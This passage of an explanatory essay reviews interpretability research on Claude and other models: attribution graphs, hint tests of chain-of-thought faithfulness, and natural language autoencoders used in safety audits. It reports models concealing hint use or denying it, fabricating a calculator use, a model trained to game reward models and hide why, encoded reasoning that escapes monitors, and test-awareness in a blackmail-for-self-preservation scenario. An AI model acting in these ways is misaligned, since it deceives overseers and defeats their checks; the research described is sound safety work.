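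Neither pathway is enough alone, but together they give the answer, because 95 is the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also describes a third pathway of intermediate precision.

The lookup step is there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers a and b directly computes something like h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b), with a separate contribution from each number. It follows that

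h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their sum.

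Lindsey and colleagues repeated the tracing for the conversation in which Claude explained its method, and found that the same features produced the 95. So the model had not switched to the school method in the chat. They attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that made its answers more accurate, and neither process requires the explanation to match the method.

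### How the researchers traced the computation

Ameisen and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding an activation, a transcoder predicts what the model's MLPs will output, so it can stand in for them. At each layer ℓ it computes

a_ℓ = f(W_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = V₁→ℓ a₁ + V₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Vℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, f sets weak values to zero, a_ℓ lists the strengths of the features at that layer, ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP, and W and V are learned matrices. A feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one, which shortens the chains researchers have to follow. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token.

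Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a substitute network made of parts that people can label. To study one prompt, the researchers correct the transcoder's errors by adding separate "error" terms. They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much information each position takes from each earlier one. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the substitute works the same way as Claude.

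An attribution graph is a diagram of this computation. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has strength a_s × w, where a_s is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection. If s has an activity of 2 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 1 to the input of t. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph accounts for the activity of every feature in it.

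A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which still explain about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the result is a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6" this way, the last-digit pathway shut down, but the estimate of about 92 changed little. Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

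The estimate's survival is more informative. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should disturb both digits. The graph is incomplete and can't rule out another pathway in which Claude does carry, but even then Claude's explanation would have left out the estimate.

Claude also uses the lookup feature in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. The feature for 6 and 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 = 18 does.

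Labelling was difficult even for addition. Working only from examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented "the sum ends in 5". They could correct such mistakes by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. They expect labels to be much less reliable for features such as those involved in refusing a request, where there is no complete list of inputs to check.

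### An explanation that could have failed

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by recalling a memorised association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

The attribution graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

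If Claude had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state in the middle should have made no such difference. The two-step explanation predicted one word out of the tens of thousands in the model's vocabulary. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

The objection Makelov and colleagues raised about patches in GPT-2 applies less to this intervention. They were concerned with directions that a search had chosen for their effect on the answer, whereas the transcoder learned its features by reproducing the MLPs' outputs. The values the researchers imposed could still be unusual, and some swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger intervention. But if the swaps worked through a dormant pathway, that pathway would have to produce the right capital by coincidence.

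The two-step explanation is still incomplete, because the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. It would be wrong to conclude from the Sacramento result that Claude reasons only in two steps.

### How much of the model the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary for general readers, that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

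Without its error terms, the substitute network is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases, after the easiest predictions were excluded. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues instead report an average error of 21.7 per cent in reproducing the MLPs' outputs. The error terms are unexplained. For one malware request with scrambled spelling, they made up almost all of the graph over the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

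Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap in the explanation. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter in the question but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step took place in the attention heads.

The substitute can also reach the right values through different steps from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. They also usually tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. The method is therefore better supported for broad claims, such as that a Texas step exists, than for claims about the strength of individual arrows.

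### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude explained its sum after answering 95, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model produces all such explanations the same way it produces answers, by predicting likely text, without using a record of its own computation. He proposes calling them "exoplanations".

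The addition example fits this view, but Sarkar goes further and says that an accurate self-report is impossible if the model has no access to information about how it produced the answer. That condition may not hold, because attention heads can read activations from earlier positions, so some traces of the computation are available when the model writes its explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses them.

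His argument is weaker for a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The model reads this text as it goes, so the text can influence the answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed presented chains of thought as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three such chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did compute the square root of 64. When it required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly, the model claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

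In the third case, the user also suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. The same change to the square root problem did not change the result. The researchers chose these examples with a good idea of what they would find. The graph did not show why Claude attended to the suggestion.

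### Hints that models use without mentioning

Most studies of written reasoning add a hint to a question, then check whether it changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it, without looking inside the model. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this design with tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. They biased the prompts, for instance by having a supposed expert suggest an answer or by giving examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models shifted towards the suggested answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning.

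Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

These rates are out of date because newer models have replaced both. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts both experiments and repeats the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in a written hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 per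 cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and three other language models judged the texts in which it found none.

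| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

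The two columns describe the same texts. The gap for the professor is probably so large because the phrase search counts any mention, even if the model then presents its answer as its own conclusion. The results can therefore depend as much on the judge as on the model.

The newer figures are also not reliable evidence of progress. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found for the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed since the earlier test.

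Someone who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### What silence about a hint can show

A hint test gives good evidence that the hint changed the answer, because the researcher changed only the hint. It also shows that the model's written reasoning left out something that affected the answer. It does not show how the model used the hint, or whether the steps it wrote down affected the answer too. Graphs and interventions can provide evidence about that, as they did for the cosine.

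Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any short text must leave out most of a large computation. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts did not mention the hint. They then looked for signs that these texts mattered anyway.

They first replaced the whole text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of the silent cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model.

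They also separated two routes by which a hint could act. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, x the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint, and c_h the reasoning written with it. Then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 10 per cent. If adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it raises the probability to 30 per cent, the direct effect is 20 points. If removing the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability to 35 per cent, the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models on every task, although the written reasoning never mentioned the professor.

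So the written reasoning helped determine the model's answer. But text that affects an answer can still mislead its reader. Claude's false cosine of 0.8 would have a large indirect effect, since the next step multiplies it by 5, but the model had derived it from the answer it was supposed to justify.

Their other argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. With the professor hint, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90 per cent of the time. That figure can be high even when a model rarely mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in only a tenth of its attempts has an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16. Someone who reads only one of those attempts has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no mention of it. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts barely helped the small models.

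Zaman and Srivastava also report that their automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions of the hint, with 36 per cent precision and 31 per cent recall. The result with the three dots still held when they kept only texts with none of the hint's words.

A model's explanation can be false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reports of reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using one. Lack of space may excuse a model for not mentioning a hint, but not for denying that it saw one.

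### Tasks that a model cannot do without writing

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) offers a more practical defence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but argues that developers who monitor a model may not need a complete account of each decision. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps with long calculations and plans. A person adding 36 and 59 doesn't need paper, but someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers has to write down the intermediate results, and an observer can read them.

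Similarly, a language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, but it can extend a calculation by writing down a result and reading it back. Using a short hint takes very little computation, so hint tests mostly examine cases where a model has the least need to write down intermediate results.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by corrupting the reasoning and letting the model continue. The model usually ignored the corrupted steps and still got the right answer on questions that were easy for it, but on hard ones it followed the written steps even when they were wrong. Difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation that the analysis could explain across 28,584 continuations, and the type of corruption accounted for 0.8 per cent. Difficulty is relative to the model, so a stronger model may solve a problem without the written steps that a weaker one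 needs. Training for reasoning also partly changed the pattern.

These experiments tested whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the text reflects the computation that produced it. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning steps in text whose wording does not reveal them. An observer might therefore correctly conclude that the model relied on the text but misunderstand what information the model took from it.

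## Anthropic's translations of Claude's internal states into text

A model's chain of thought may not reveal the computation behind it, so Anthropic has tried to get descriptions from the model's activations instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool that turns a single activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic has since used the tool to examine new versions of Claude before releasing them.

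These paragraphs make activations interpretable to far more people than earlier tools did, because nobody has to label anything or read a diagram to use them. However, they also contain many false statements.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The model itself stays unchanged.

1. The *verbalizer* gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of the numbers that would normally represent one token of the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short pieces of text.
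2. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the activation or the original text, and outputs a list of numbers.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one,

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

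Each training step adjusts both copies. The reconstructor learns to produce output closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.4, training favours the first, whatever its content.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which Korznikov and colleagues also used for sparse autoencoders. If always answering with the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

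The significance of a score in that range depends on how varied the activations are. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites work by Hu and Greenblatt, who used competition maths problems to test the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, always predicting the average activation for those problems gave a smaller error than the NLA did. When the problems were versions of a single question with different prices, the fixed prediction also had a smaller error than the NLAs for two larger models. An NLA can therefore distinguish very different texts, such as a recipe and a court report, but still miss most of the difference between two similar calculations.

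### Why the descriptions need not be true

Exact copies of a model respond with nonsense when used as verbalizers, because they have never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies some initial training. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list.

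Claude saw only the text, so its lists were guesses about what a model might be processing, and they mostly described the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage, and training on the reconstruction error roughly doubled it. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style helped keep the descriptions readable.

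A description can lower the rebuilding error whatever its sentences mean, because it only has to work for the reconstructor. In some early runs without the initial training, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the finished NLAs by shuffling the pieces of each description, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor does not depend much on exact wording.

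A code that consistently swapped one meaning for another could still pass those tests. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. If every description swapped "French" and "German" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the rebuilt activations and the FVE would not change, but a human reader would get the language wrong each time.

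The proof concerns what the score can guarantee, but real NLAs seem to stay closer to ordinary English. Denamganaï tested an NLA's descriptions on a reconstructor that had never trained with its verbalizer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new reconstructor did as well as the original. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the verbalizer had developed their own conventions. But both NLAs also produced many plain English sentences that were false.

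### Findings that other methods confirmed

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. After a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

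To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they took the difference,

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

They then added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to Claude's activation at the line break. When Δ was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

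Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme in a more direct version of the test, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced its activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description instead of adding a push in that direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku did change its rhyme when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too rough.

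The evidence is better in a case where the NLA helped the researchers find a fault in Claude's training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious clue. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before it began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

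Claude seemed to have learned to guess a user's "real" language from tiny hints. The researchers suspected that this came from training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. This evidence does not depend on trusting the NLA, because anyone with access to the training data can read the examples. Retraining Claude without them would be a stronger test.

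#### The audit of a deliberately misaligned model

The third success came from a contest with a known answer. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the weaknesses of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first gave it documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

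Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate this model. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented faults in reward models, not just notice the chocolate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

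In a typical successful investigation, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. This was an advantage on a hard task, but at least 85 per cent of the investigations still failed. NLAs did not help the agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours, nor did they help agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training. In those documents, a search for "reward model" found the fictional study almost at once.

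It is also uncertain where the successful descriptions came from. The NLA's own training data did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned from them. The verbalizer could have read the motive from the activation, or recognised chocolate in a recipe and supplied the rest from memory. This hardly matters to an auditor if the lead is correct, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the model was computing at that token. An NLA trained at a later layer often mentioned the individual preferences but not reward models. This suggests that the descriptions depend partly on the activation, since a verbalizer working from memory alone should do equally well at either layer.

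### Invented details

The descriptions of the rabbit couplet also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. Such inventions, or confabulations, are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and check each one against the text Claude had been reading. The text supported 64 per cent of claims about themes, 28 per cent of claims about named people or things, and 24 per cent of claims about specific details such as quotations.

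The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

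Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. This is sensible, but a theme with 64 per cent support is still wrong about a third of the time. The figures also cover only claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what Claude was thinking, because there is nothing to check them against.

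The smaller NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are less accurate. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of these NLAs' assertions. One passage gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

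A language model that read only these descriptions could still pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. From the three wrong names together, for example, a reader can infer that the passage is about someone's real name, and the wrong names are even close to its spelling.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce confabulation, because true claims help the reconstruction more than false ones, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and measured an index that combined unsupported claims with faults in the writing. The index rose with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), and the correlations between the two ranged from 0.78 to 0.96.

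Bazzani and Mossing tried to correct this by also rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, but doing so only in a short final phase substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims, with little loss elsewhere. However, the judge that gave the rewards ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. A reader may trust such an NLA more on every subject, even though the judge never checked the claims that a safety audit most needs.

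### An NLA that started with false descriptions

In August 2026, Zhang and Turner, whose experiment Lek and colleagues cite, examined how much the finished descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75.

They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's guesses. The Roman senator Cato was known for ending his speeches this way, and the sentence presumably doesn't reflect anything Qwen thinks. After the initial training, the verbalizer repeated the sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 steps of training on the rebuilding error, about an eighth of the total. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never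 changes uses up some of them without helping the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

Next they asked Claude to express a love of Carthage in its guesses in a way that would be hard to remove. One guess compared the progress of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9 per cent of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6 per cent. At the end two in a thousand did, and neither expressed any affection for the city.

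In the most important test, the researchers told Claude to identify the relevant features and then write related nonsense instead. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Another instance of Claude later judged the finished NLAs' claims on 1,000 new texts.

Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is objectively true of the text, such as the claim that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. In research on explanations, plausibility usually means how convincing people find an explanation. They avoided the word "true" because it might suggest that the claim is true of Qwen's computation, which they could not check. A claim that is false of the text probably does not describe the computation either, but they could not rule out that it does.

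| Claude's initial guesses | FVE after initial training | Final FVE | Plausible claims after initial training | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA that began with nonsense rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, but 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Training made its claims only slightly more accurate and made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate.

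The experiments with Carthage show that training removes material that carries no information about the activation, but false statements can carry a lot of information about it. If the verbalizer mentions Portuguese fishing villages whenever a text concerns Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn that the villages indicate those crafts. The few true parts of the descriptions may also account for much of the reconstruction's accuracy. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie about it, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token mattered far more to the reconstruction than the other two. An NLA that Zhang and Turner trained to write only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

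The experiment used one small and fairly old model with little training data, and even its ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so it does not show that descriptions of Claude are 99 per cent false, or even 92 per cent. But it does show that a high FVE is no evidence of accuracy. The comparison with Claude supports this too, because the NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, at 0.61, but made far more true claims.

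### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem goes beyond invented details. They imagine a description in which one clause gives words that a state is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another describes the model as choosing to break bad news gently. Only the first clause is needed to identify the state, while the second explains what the state does.

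The reconstructor only has to rebuild the right activation, and the first clause may be enough for that. If so, deleting the second clause would not affect the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test does not resolve this objection, because they deleted only claims about the text. Nobody has shown that true claims about a model's processing help the reconstruction more than false ones.

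An intervention could distinguish the two versions. If the state really softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter. Šekrst and Geld take their standard from Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Texas and California, in which the explanation led to a prediction that Claude's behaviour could have refuted.

The edited descriptions seem to provide such a test. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation at the end of the line of code. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random vector.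 This is a better test than the rhyme, where adding an activation built from the word "mouse" might simply make Claude more likely to write "mouse".

The edit did not name any odd number, so its effect must have depended on something like the meaning of "penalty". Šekrst and Geld accept the result but offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. Claude might obey such an instruction whatever its activation had represented before. Even if the original state did influence the choice, it could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain numbers, and the edit would push all three in the same direction. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of Claude.

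The edits weaken one possible conclusion from the argument, that the characterising part of a description is useless. Here that part led to an experiment that could have failed, and it succeeded. But Šekrst and Geld are right that the evidence came from Claude's behaviour. The FVE would have been just as high if the push had done nothing. A useful control would be to add the same vector at a token where the description does not mention rewards. If the vector worked equally well there, that would support the weaker reading.

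#### Do the descriptions help predict behaviour?

Later experiments have tested whether NLA descriptions help readers understand a model's behaviour, and the results mostly agree with Šekrst and Geld. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from models in ordinary use and measured how often each one occurred after changes to the prompt. They then showed an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use an NLA or one of two other tools that read activations. None of the agents with these tools did better than an agent that only read the transcript.

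In one case, a model made a mistake in a program because of misleading parameter names, and the NLA's description helped the agent see this. In other cases the descriptions missed the relevant point or misled the agent. They usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the causal link between them. The behaviours were simpler than those in a typical safety audit, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive.

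Denamganaï compared NLA descriptions with short accounts of conversations. An automatic reader given a description could often identify which conversation an account belonged to, but it was much worse at choosing between a true account and versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale from 0 (no useful evidence) to 100 (a perfect ranking), a language model scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma when it read the descriptions, and 92 to 100 when it read the transcript.

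Those accounts concerned facts that anyone could find in the transcript. Denamganaï also tested one fact that the transcript did not show, namely whether a hint had caused the model's answer. A simple probe could find this in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence on the other side. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a text and asked it to guess the writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It usually guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions brought out information that the model used but could not readily report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the benefit may be small when a more capable model is available to read the text, though auditors of the most capable models don't have one.

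### Descriptions in which Claude suspects a test

Anthropic's most consequential use of NLAs is in safety tests. These tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In one simulation, Claude learns that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined in one run without mentioning any suspicion, but an NLA description of its internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

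To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of Claude's internal states at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted Claude as aware of being tested if a language model found a reference to a test in at least one description. By this measure, Claude was aware in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations.

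The measure is very sensitive because it counts a response as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. The low figure for real conversations shows that such mistakes are rare in ordinary text. They could be more common in text that looks like an exam, which is where the measure matters.

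Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three checks. References to tests were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use. They became more common when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards those from a prompt that announced a test, and less common when the push was in the opposite direction. When Claude rewrote the test questions to sound like real requests, the references became less common or stayed as common as before. One multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab.

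These are good reasons to think that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but they do not establish that it is a suspicion of being tested. A person can recognise an old exam question in a colleague's email without believing that the colleague is examining them. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only the artificial style of a prompt or the format of a benchmark would respond to all three changes in the same way. Some of the descriptions that counted as aware support this reading. One described the text as "consistent with swebench task format", and another mentioned a question in the style of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

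The blackmail description is harder to read this way, because it attributes a judgement about manipulation to Claude. But it is also a claim about the model's processing, and nobody knows how often such claims are wrong. A verbalizer is a language model too, and may have learned how such stories usually end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer has less room for new inferences than Claude would have if someone asked it afterwards, because the verbalizer receives only one activation. This is reasonable speculation, but they also acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains.

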